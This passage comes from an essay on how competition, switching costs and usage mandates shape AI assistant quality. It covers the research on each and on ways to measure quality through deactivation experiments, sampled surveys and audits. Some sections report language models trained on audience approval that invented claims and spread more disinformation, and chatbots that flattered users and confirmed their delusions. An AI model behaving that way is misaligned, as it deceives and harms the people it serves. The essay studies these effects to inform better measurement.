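Regulators could remove the advantage of size by requiring the platforms to share their data, but the platforms would then experiment too little. A platform has to try unfamiliar recommendations to find out which are good, and its users have to put up with the bad ones. Each user would rather join a platform that experiments less and learns from the other platform's experiments. A platform that did the amount of experimenting that is best for everyone would therefore lose its users. In the examples that Jagadeesan and colleagues construct, the result with shared data falls between the worst and best results without it.

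How much this matters for AI assistants depends on how much their developers learn from users. Cursor can turn programmers' reactions into an improved model every few hours, so a rival with few users might struggle to catch up even with a better training method. A developer that relies mainly on public text and paid raters gains less from having many users. In the theoretical model, the problem disappears if users care only about the next recommendation, because they have no reason to prefer the platform that will learn faster.

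### Competition between biased providers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They conclude that a person can get good advice even when every available AI provider has its own agenda, if those agendas differ in the right way.

The condition concerns utilities, which are numbers for how much someone values each outcome. The user's utility must lie close to the convex hull of the providers' utilities, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. If the user takes action $a$ when the true state of the world is $y$, the condition is

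$$u(a,y)\approx w_1U_1(a,y)+\dots+w_kU_k(a,y)+c$$

Here $u$ is the user's utility, $U_1$ to $U_k$ are the providers' utilities, and the weights $w$ are zero or more and add up to one. The constant $c$ doesn't matter because it is the same for every outcome. The largest gap between the two sides is $\varepsilon$.

Collina and colleagues use the example of a doctor choosing between assistants made by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each values a good treatment as much as the doctor does but gets a bonus of 4 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. For a patient who would do better on drug A, the values might be:

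| Prescription | Value to the doctor | Value to company A | Value to company B | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Drug B | 6 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

Company B would recommend the wrong drug. But the average of the two companies' values is always exactly 2 more than the doctor's value, so the condition holds with $\varepsilon=0$.

To see why this helps, suppose drug A is better for half of all patients and drug B is better for the other half, by the same margin. The doctor uses company A's assistant, which always recommends drug A. This is worth 7 on average to the doctor and 7 to company B. If company B offered honest advice, the doctor would switch and get 8, and company B would get 10. Company B might prefer to be only slightly more honest than company A, but company A could then win the doctor back by becoming slightly more honest than company B.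 This would continue until the doctor got honest advice.

Collina and colleagues prove that the user gets within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned model would provide. One version of the result applies when a user, or the user's employer, tests all the providers and signs a contract with the best. If the employer chooses, the guarantee covers the employer's interests, and the staff's only where they coincide.

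The result depends on the providers having different biases. If the maker of drug A sponsored both assistants, both companies would value drug A too highly, and no weighted average would remove the bias. Neither company would gain by offering honest advice, so even a doctor who could switch freely would find that both assistants recommended drug A to everyone. AI developers could have a similar problem if they all train on approval from people who like flattery.

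Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of AI judgements come closer to human ones. They had a language model rate films using 100 differently worded prompts and compared its ratings with people's. The best weighted combination had about 75% less error than the best single prompt, but a plain average did worse than that prompt, so the errors didn't just cancel out. The researchers also found that combining the opinions of nine language models matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any one model did. These tests support the idea that a good combination often exists, but they don't involve companies with money at stake. The theory also assumes that users can work out how good each assistant is and make the best possible use of it.

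### Separate models for separate users

People want different things, and a provider may care more about some of them than others. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users and finds that the outcome depends on whether providers can offer each user a different model.

Suppose two rival firms, X and Y, want the same market forecast. One AI provider would like X to have it, but cares three times as much about keeping it from Y. The other provider has the opposite preference. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, both may make their forecasts useless, and neither can gain by changing its model alone. If they can personalise their models, the first provider gives X a good forecast and the second gives Y one.

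If providers personalise their products and a condition similar to the earlier one holds, every user does about as well as they would with an aligned provider that has only the information all the providers share. This remains true for existing users when someone with very different wishes joins the market. Without personalisation, a new user can make everyone else worse off.

This protection depends on each user being able to choose another provider. Personalisation could harm captive users. In the complaint game described earlier, a company may give in to captive users because it can't distinguish them from customers who would leave. But a company that can offer each user a different model can keep the users who can leave happy and neglect the rest.

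### Training a model to win an audience

In these models, users choose well because they know what they are getting. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what a language model learns when it must win over people who see only its text. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write product pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each wrote two versions of every text, and another language model simulated 20 people who chose between them. The trained model then learned to write more like the winning version and, in one form of the training, to predict the audience's reasons. El and Zou instructed both models to stay truthful.

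El and Zou used a further model to check the texts for faults. These are the percentages of texts with each fault before and after the training that included the audience's reasons:

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in product pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
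| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, and the tenth, Llama's disinformation on social media, fell. The most striking increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose 189%, but only about three percentage points. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but disinformation in election statements did not. Training a model to win approval seems to make it somewhat less honest in most of these settings, though not reliably in all of them.

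El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama and one from the original. People preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. They were free to choose either version but couldn't check the claims. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product information didn't mention the material. A buyer might discover the mistake and shop elsewhere next time. In another, a trained model changed the number of deaths in a bombing from at least 78 to 80, and few readers would find out. El and Zou suggest that training on real users might do less damage, since people can use outside knowledge to punish invented claims.

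### Code Orange

OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows how competition can work against a safety improvement. In August, a few months after withdrawing the flattering update to GPT-4o, the company released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o. But some users missed GPT-4o's warmth and protested.

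In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

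The memo doesn't prove that OpenAI made ChatGPT less safe to reach this target. A company can also attract daily users by giving better answers, and OpenAI said an update that October helped the model recognise people in distress. Some of the warmth that users missed may have been good for them. Still, OpenAI faced this pressure because its users could leave, and they were less attracted to a model that was safer for some of them.

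A target for total users also gives a company little reason to prevent rare harms, however severe. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all of them had left, the loss would have been about a seventieth of the increase targeted in the memo. Some of the people in most danger did not leave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users who came back every day and talked to the chatbot for hours while it confirmed their false beliefs.

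### Faults that keep people coming back

People leave because of faults they notice and dislike. If an assistant loses their files, they will look for another. If it agrees with everything they say, they may not recognise this as a fault, or may enjoy it. If it gives a user unfair advice about their partner, the partner bears much of the harm but doesn't decide whether the user keeps the assistant.

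The staying formula from the earlier worked example shows how this affects retention. In that formula, $x$ was the product's value to the user, but people can act only on how good a product seems. Suppose an assistant seems exactly as good as its rival, and an update makes it more flattering, so that it seems half a point better but serves people half a point worse. A different update that scrambles the layout of documents would make the assistant both seem and be half a point worse.

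| Users who stay | No switching cost | Switching cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 50% | 99.75% |
| After the flattering update | 62% | 99.85% |
| After the update that scrambles documents | 38% | 99.59% |

When users are free to leave, retention is much more sensitive to both updates. A developer would quickly drop the update that scrambles documents, but would also have a much stronger reason to keep the one that flatters users. When users cannot leave, retention gives the developer little reason to do either, though training on their thumbs-up ratings could still produce a flattering assistant.

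Competition may do more to reduce flattery as people learn to recognise it, which is easier when they can compare rival chatbots. If enough people prefer candid answers, a developer could win customers by providing them. That hasn't happened automatically, and it is less likely among people who use a chatbot because it agrees with them.

### When people leave, their data goes too

Departures cause a different problem for a developer that trains on its users' behaviour. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with a minority accent. Some speakers with that accent stop using it, so the next version learns from fewer of them and may understand them even less well, causing more of them to leave.

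They describe the size of a group with a simple equation:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t\,\nu(R_t)+b$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the expected number of users from the group in period $t$, $R_t$ is their average error, $\nu(R_t)$ is the share who stay given that error, and $b$ is the number of newcomers. Suppose two groups each gain 100 newcomers a month and keep 90% of their existing users. Each settles at 1,000 users. If one group's retention falls to 50%, that group shrinks to 200, and its share of the data falls from one half to one sixth.

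The developer could easily misread the overall figures. Retention across both groups drops from 90% to 70% when the trouble starts, then climbs back to 83% as the dissatisfied group shrinks, even though the product hasn't improved for anybody. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy, which can rise overall because the people a system serves badly make up less and less of the average.

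This can happen even if the system starts out fair. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues began with two groups of equal size and a model that was about equally accurate for both. Small random differences in accuracy made one group shrink slightly, and the model then adapted to the other. After 500 rounds, the shrinking group had almost disappeared.

Their remedy gives extra weight in training to the examples the model handles worst, which doesn't require the developer to know who belongs to which group. They tested it on software that suggests the next word as someone types, using tweets in African-American English and in standard American English. Paid participants copied out tweets with the software's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers then used those answers to simulate who would leave over time. For African-American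 English, the remedy raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight loss for the other group. But the method can treat deliberate sabotage as the needs of a minority, because both produce large errors.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that some common fairness rules can make a group shrink faster, because they equalise something other than what makes people leave. If people leave because of errors, the developer needs to equalise errors across groups.

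Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, worked out when a recommendation system keeps both users with mainstream tastes and users with niche ones. In their model, people use the system more after a good recommendation and less after a bad one. Both groups stay if the data make their tastes easy to tell apart. If their tastes are harder to distinguish, niche users start to leave once the mainstream group's share passes a threshold. In one simulation the threshold was 35%, so the system lost its niche users even though the two groups were the same size.

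The threshold can also move as people's habits change. In another simulation, use by both groups rose at first, so a developer who checked early would have seen nothing wrong. But the threshold then fell from 53% to 49%, below the mainstream group's 50% share, and the niche users eventually stopped coming.

Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Nearly half of the users who mostly chose niche music stopped using the platform for at least 30 days, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music. Poor recommendations may not explain the whole difference, since the two groups could differ in other ways. But the model predicted the same pattern when the researchers fitted it to the platform's data.

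Captive users, by contrast, remain in the data. If an employer requires everyone to use a speech recogniser, people with the minority accent will keep correcting its mistakes, at least until they give up. The developer's training data may therefore represent the workforce better than it would if people were free to leave.

### What exit is necessary for

Users' freedom to leave makes retention informative. It also means that a company can lose a customer whether or not anyone there agrees with the customer's reasons for leaving. Complaints and deleted suggestions can reveal a fault too, but someone at the company then has to decide that it is worth fixing.

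People can also leave without being able to explain what is wrong, so departures and falling use can expose problems that a reward model misses, as falling use did with version V12 of Meta's chatbot characters. Leaving protects the person who leaves, even if the developer learns nothing from it. These are the best reasons to want users to be free to leave, and surveys of users who cannot leave can't fully provide the same benefits.

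The best argument against relying on exit is that a developer can lose customers by doing the right thing. When people like something that harms them, a company that removes it may lose them to a competitor that keeps it, and easier switching makes that loss larger. Rules that help people leave can't solve this problem, because the people affected don't want to leave.

When users become free to leave, a developer should therefore trust its retention figures more as evidence of whether the product is reliable and useful from day to day, but no more than before as evidence of whether it flatters people or encourages false beliefs.

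## Measuring quality without relying on exit

A company can find out whether people would be better off without its product by releasing a few randomly chosen users and comparing them with users who carry on as before.

### Paying people to stop

Economists developed this method for social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues asked American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They randomly chose some of those who would accept $102 or less to deactivate for all four weeks. The control group deactivated for one day.

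People who left Facebook for four weeks gained about an hour a day and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, enough to move an average person up three or four places in a line of 100. They knew less about the news. Several weeks later, they were still using the Facebook app about 22% less than the control group. The typical user had asked for about $100 to leave, so people can put a high price on a product and still be slightly happier without it.

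Two larger experiments before the 2020 election found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* reports that deactivating Facebook for six weeks improved users' emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with deactivating it for one week. The same comparison for Instagram showed an improvement of 0.041 standard deviations.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to AI assistants. The participants were 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and the groups still differed two weeks after the study ended. People who stopped using AI also met others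 in person more often, and some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. The study found no effect on their working hours, emotional state or broader well-being.

Ratings could hardly have revealed this, because someone who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT has no reason to click thumbs-down, even if they would otherwise have phoned their sister for one.

The effect on loneliness is small and calls for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the 14-day group finished the study, compared with 74% of the other group. About a fifth of the finishers in the 14-day group used AI when they weren't supposed to. The method is fairly cheap, though, since payments would have totaled about $40,000 if everyone had finished and complied.

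### Who agrees to stop

These experiments leave out people who won't give up the product for the money on offer. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. It paid 57 of them $50 an hour to work on their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed.

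The ten programmers who had also taken part in an earlier METR study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took an estimated 4% less. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true saving was larger, because the study was missing the tasks and programmers that would have shown this.

The people who can't manage without a product may also be the ones it has harmed. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go four working days without language models and keep a diary. All ten said the tools had held back their skills. One student said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A study of ten volunteers can't show how common such dependence is, but their diaries could help researchers decide what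 to measure in a larger study.

An employer could avoid some of this selection by exempting randomly chosen staff from a usage mandate. It wouldn't need to make them stop. The effect of stopping, for those who stop because of the exemption, is

$$\frac{\text{average result with exemption}-\text{average result without}}{\text{share who stop with exemption}-\text{share who stop without}}$$

Suppose 500 of 1,000 employees receive an exemption and 40% of them stop using the assistant, while the other 500 must keep using it. The exempt group's reports average four errors, and the other group's average five. The one-error difference comes from only the 40% who stopped, so stopping reduced their errors by an average of 1/0.4, or 2.5, per report.

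This calculation assumes that the exemption affected errors only by letting people stop using the assistant. The calculation would be wrong if employees who kept using it made fewer errors because they no longer had to rush through a quota. The comparison also shows only whether the assistant is better than whatever people use instead. To find out whether a rival assistant is better, the employer has to give it to some of the exempt employees.

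### When people need to stop together

Exempting one person at a time doesn't work well for products with network effects. In the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, students wanted to be paid to leave TikTok by themselves but would have paid for everyone on campus to leave. Non-users felt even more strongly. Among them, 83% would have paid something for a campus without TikTok, and 56% for one without Instagram. An experiment that recruits only users doesn't measure the preferences of non-users.

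The remedy is to randomise whole groups, such as classes or office teams. This takes more people, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. For groups of $m$ people whose results have a within-group correlation of $\rho$, the required sample grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With teams of 50 and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so 1,000 employees provide about as much information as 290 people assigned individually.

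Outages sometimes cut off everyone's access at once. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, studied ChatGPT outages in 2023. According to SMU, where they did the research, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during eight major outages. A fall in trading during an outage of a few hours is good evidence that investors relied on a tool they expected to have, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT had been giving them good advice.

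Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 let researchers study the quality of people's work without the tool. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used data on more than 36,000 people to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In the short term, less experienced programmers produced more and better code after the ban. Experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. An average over both groups would have hidden that the tool seemed to be holding some people back.

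Natural experiments cost little, but researchers can't choose when one happens or who loses access. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that researchers often lack detailed data on individual tasks, which makes it hard to find out why performance changed.

### Asking people who didn't volunteer

A developer that can't take the product away from anyone can still measure satisfaction by surveying users it selects, rather than relying on those who choose to leave ratings. Suppose half of an assistant's 100,000 users are satisfied. If 22% of the satisfied users and 18% of the dissatisfied users rate it, the developer receives 20,000 ratings, of which 55% are positive. A random sample of 100 users would typically give a result at least as close to the true 50%, if all of them answered.

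*Missing data as data* gives a formula for this effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be as accurate as the volunteers':

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Here $f$ is the share of users who give a rating, and $\rho$ is the correlation between giving a rating and being satisfied. In the example, $f$ is 0.2 and $\rho$ is only 0.05, which gives 0.25 × 400, or 100. If the assistant had ten million users with the same habits, the developer would receive two million ratings, but they would still be only as informative as 100 random answers. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng called this the big data paradox, because a huge sample makes people very confident in a wrong answer.

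*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two 2021 surveys of vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, overestimated first-dose vaccination by an average of 37%. The smaller one, with about 2,700 respondents and a more carefully designed sample, had an average error of 14%. That is much better but still poor, so careful sampling doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

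People in a random sample can also refuse to reply. In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed choosing some of the non-responders at random and trying much harder to reach them. Suppose an employer surveys 1,000 randomly chosen staff, and 400 reply, of whom 70% want to keep the AI assistant. An outside interviewer then meets 60 of the 600 who didn't reply, during paid hours, and finds that 40% of them want to keep it. The estimate for all staff is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40%, or 52%, with a margin of error of about eight points. The interviews are expensive, but they correct for differences between staff who reply and staff who don't, which adding thousands of volunteers would not do.

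Employees who fear their manager may still give a false answer. Stanley Warner proposed a way around this in 1965. In a common version, each employee tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer "yes" whatever they think, and on tails they truthfully answer whether they would stop using the assistant if they could. If 70% answer "yes", about 50 points come from the employees who tossed heads. The other 20 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40% of staff would stop. A manager who sees a "yes" can't tell what that person thinks. The employer needs about three and a half times as many respondents as a direct question would require for the same precision, and employees have to trust the method enough to follow the instructions.

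Asking users later can also reveal the delayed regret that Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude would have missed. A developer could choose conversations at random and ask the users a week later whether they acted on the answer and would do so again. This would identify someone who sent a message the assistant wrote, was pleased with it, and lost a friend over it three days later. It would also identify employees who never read the answer. But it wouldn't detect a false belief the user still holds, or harm to someone else that the user never heard about.

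### Measuring results instead of opinions

People can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. In METR's first study in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Later tools are probably better, but anyone who relied on a survey of those programmers would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

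*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both opinions and results. The online retailer Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 customer service agents an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The customers were captive in a limited sense, because they couldn't take a problem with an order to another shop's help desk.

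Giving agents the assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and the estimated effect of using them in every chat was 0.18 points. The assistant made the service faster and more pleasant, but it didn't solve more problems. Customers were just as likely as before to return within three days with the same problem, which happened after 38% of chats. Among the agents who previously had the best ratings, the assistant lowered ratings and made customers more likely to return with the same problem.

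Customers rated only about 15% of the chats, whereas Alibaba could check every chat for a repeat contact. But repeat contacts, like complaints, miss customers who give up, so the service would look better if people stopped pursuing their refunds. A good outcome measure doesn't depend on the harmed person doing anything. Alibaba could, for example, choose orders at random and check whether the refund arrived.

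In education, researchers can compare the work students produce with an AI tool to what they can do without it. In a study of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. They didn't seem to realise that they had learned less. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm.

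Such tests need close supervision. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), two proctors in each computer lab used seating charts to record any student who used AI without permission.

The choice of which result to count also matters. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 programmers as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. Cumulatively, the tools increased commits (the batches of changes that programmers save) by 180%, but increased the number of projects by only 50%. An employer that counted commits would greatly overestimate its gains.

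Outcome measures can be slow and expensive, and they become less reliable once an employer attaches rewards to them. They also reflect the interests of whoever picks them. An assistant might raise sales while making a salesperson's day much duller, but the sales figures would show only the first effect. The people who have to use the product should therefore help decide what to measure.

### A button that doesn't depend on use

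When an algorithm learns from how much people use it, refusing to use it may be the only way to object. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how a separate signal could help. In the paper's model, people decide deliberately whether to start on something, but impulse determines how long they continue. The algorithm is optimized to keep them going for as long as possible.

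One of Shirali's examples is someone who wants calm music while working but also loves a certain singer, whose songs are distracting. Suppose calm music is worth $r_b=10$ to the listener and the singer is worth $r_a=8$, but the singer keeps them listening twice as long. Most other users really do want the singer, so the app plays the singer by default. To change that, the listener has to refuse the singer and get nothing for the moment. This is worthwhile only if they think far enough ahead. If $\tau$ is the number of recommendations they take into account, they need

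$$\tau>\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}=\frac{10}{2}=5$$

Now suppose the app adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it costs the listener $c=1$. Let $k$ be the time they spend on calm music divided by the time they spend on the singer, which is one half. The requirement becomes

$$\tau>\frac{r_b-(k\,r_a-c)}{r_b-r_a}=\frac{10-(4-1)}{2}=3.5$$

The button helps short-sighted people get what they want because they can communicate their preference without giving up the singer entirely. "Costly" means only that pressing the button takes some effort that the algorithm can see and brings no direct benefit, not that complaining should be difficult. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.1, the requirement drops to about three recommendations.

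This result doesn't carry over directly to captive users. In Shirali's model, a listener who presses the button also accepts the singer only about half the time. The algorithm changes its recommendations because it would otherwise lose listening time. An employee with a quota can press the button but can't use the assistant less, so the button has no effect on an algorithm that maximises use. The developer has to make the button count, for instance by including presses in the training reward.

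The employer can help by keeping clicks on the button out of usage quotas and managers' dashboards. Employees also need a way to say that they sent a query only because they had to, so that the developer can leave it out of the training data. The button should take only one click, since Mozilla's YouTube volunteers gave more feedback when it was that easy. It would still miss harms that users don't notice, as a thumbs-down does.

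### Giving complaints some force

Laws and contracts can oblige a company to respond to people who can't leave. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the employee-elected works council before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A dashboard that counts each employee's queries would normally fall under this rule, so a works council could bargain over quotas and who sees the figures. Since 2021, works councils have also been able to bring in an expert when they have to assess AI.

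The right has limits. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a works council couldn't stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what staff did in those accounts.

American screenwriters won a more direct protection by striking for nearly five months in 2023. Under the Writers Guild of America's agreement with the studios, a company can't require a writer to use AI software such as ChatGPT, but a writer may use it if the company consents. This makes usage figures somewhat more informative, since a writer who uses the software under such an agreement has probably chosen to.

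The evidence on whether representation generally improves working life is less encouraging. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer studied a Finnish law that gave employees in firms with at least 150 staff a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Productivity rose slightly. Representation didn't reduce the number of people who quit, and at most it slightly improved job security, health and pay. The representatives usually had little power to overrule managers, so the study is weaker evidence about the effects of giving employees a veto than about the effects of hearing their views.

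A 2022 OECD survey of 5,334 workers in manufacturing and finance found that workers whose employers consulted them about new technology reported better effects from AI on their performance and working conditions. Employers who consult their staff may also be better employers in other ways, which could explain the result. Nobody has yet tested this by randomly assigning works councils to companies introducing AI assistants.

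A legal right to complain also gives individuals some power. The EU's AI Act lets people report suspected breaches to a national authority. But an assistant can waste an hour of someone's day without breaking any law, so this right works better for reporting serious harms than for reporting poor quality.

Independent audits can find harm without waiting for anyone to complain or leave. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests showing that commercial face-analysis systems misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the systems again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Two companies not covered by the first audit had error rates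 of 23% and 31% for the same group.

Audits work less well when companies decide for themselves whether they need them. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and job applicants can rarely choose which tool assesses them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law leaves employers so much discretion over whether it applies to them that outsiders can't tell.

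Users can also put pressure on a developer by withholding their data. Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated these data strikes against a film recommendation system in 2019. They found that strikes could reduce its accuracy and add to the effect of a boycott, especially if many people took part. A developer can limit the damage by keeping old data or paying raters. Employees who are required to use a system may also have no control over whether their conversations go to the developer.

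A strike also has to be public, or the developer may mistake the silence for satisfaction. A works council could announce the strike and say what would end it.

### Which signals remain valid

The table shows how far each signal can be trusted as evidence of quality under each barrier to leaving. When a user faces several barriers, it is safest to trust a signal only as far as the weakest entry for those barriers allows.

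| Signal | Switching costs | Network effects | Bundling | Usage mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Partly valid, but users may have adapted | Partly valid, but don't show whether people wish the product didn't exist | Valid if users rate the assistant separately, from a random sample | Weak unless anonymous, because of fear, resentment or adaptation |
| Comparisons between answers | Valid for ranking answers, not for judging whether any is good | The same | The same | The same, if people read both answers and choose honestly |
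| Engagement | Partly valid, because users can move some tasks elsewhere | Weak, because use depends on what others do | Valid if it counts only deliberate use | Invalid for any use that the employer requires |
| Retention | Weaker as the cost rises, and almost uninformative when it is high | Weak, because people may stay only to avoid missing out | Invalid if it measures the whole bundle | Invalid while the mandate lasts |
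| Complaints | Valid for finding faults, not for counting them | The same, but non-users need a way to complain | The same, if users can complain about the assistant separately | Valid for finding faults if confidential, but silence means little |
| Outcomes | Valid with a fair comparison group | Valid if whole groups stop together and non-users are included | Valid if some users have the bundle without the assistant | Valid if some staff are exempt at random and nobody is rewarded for the measure |
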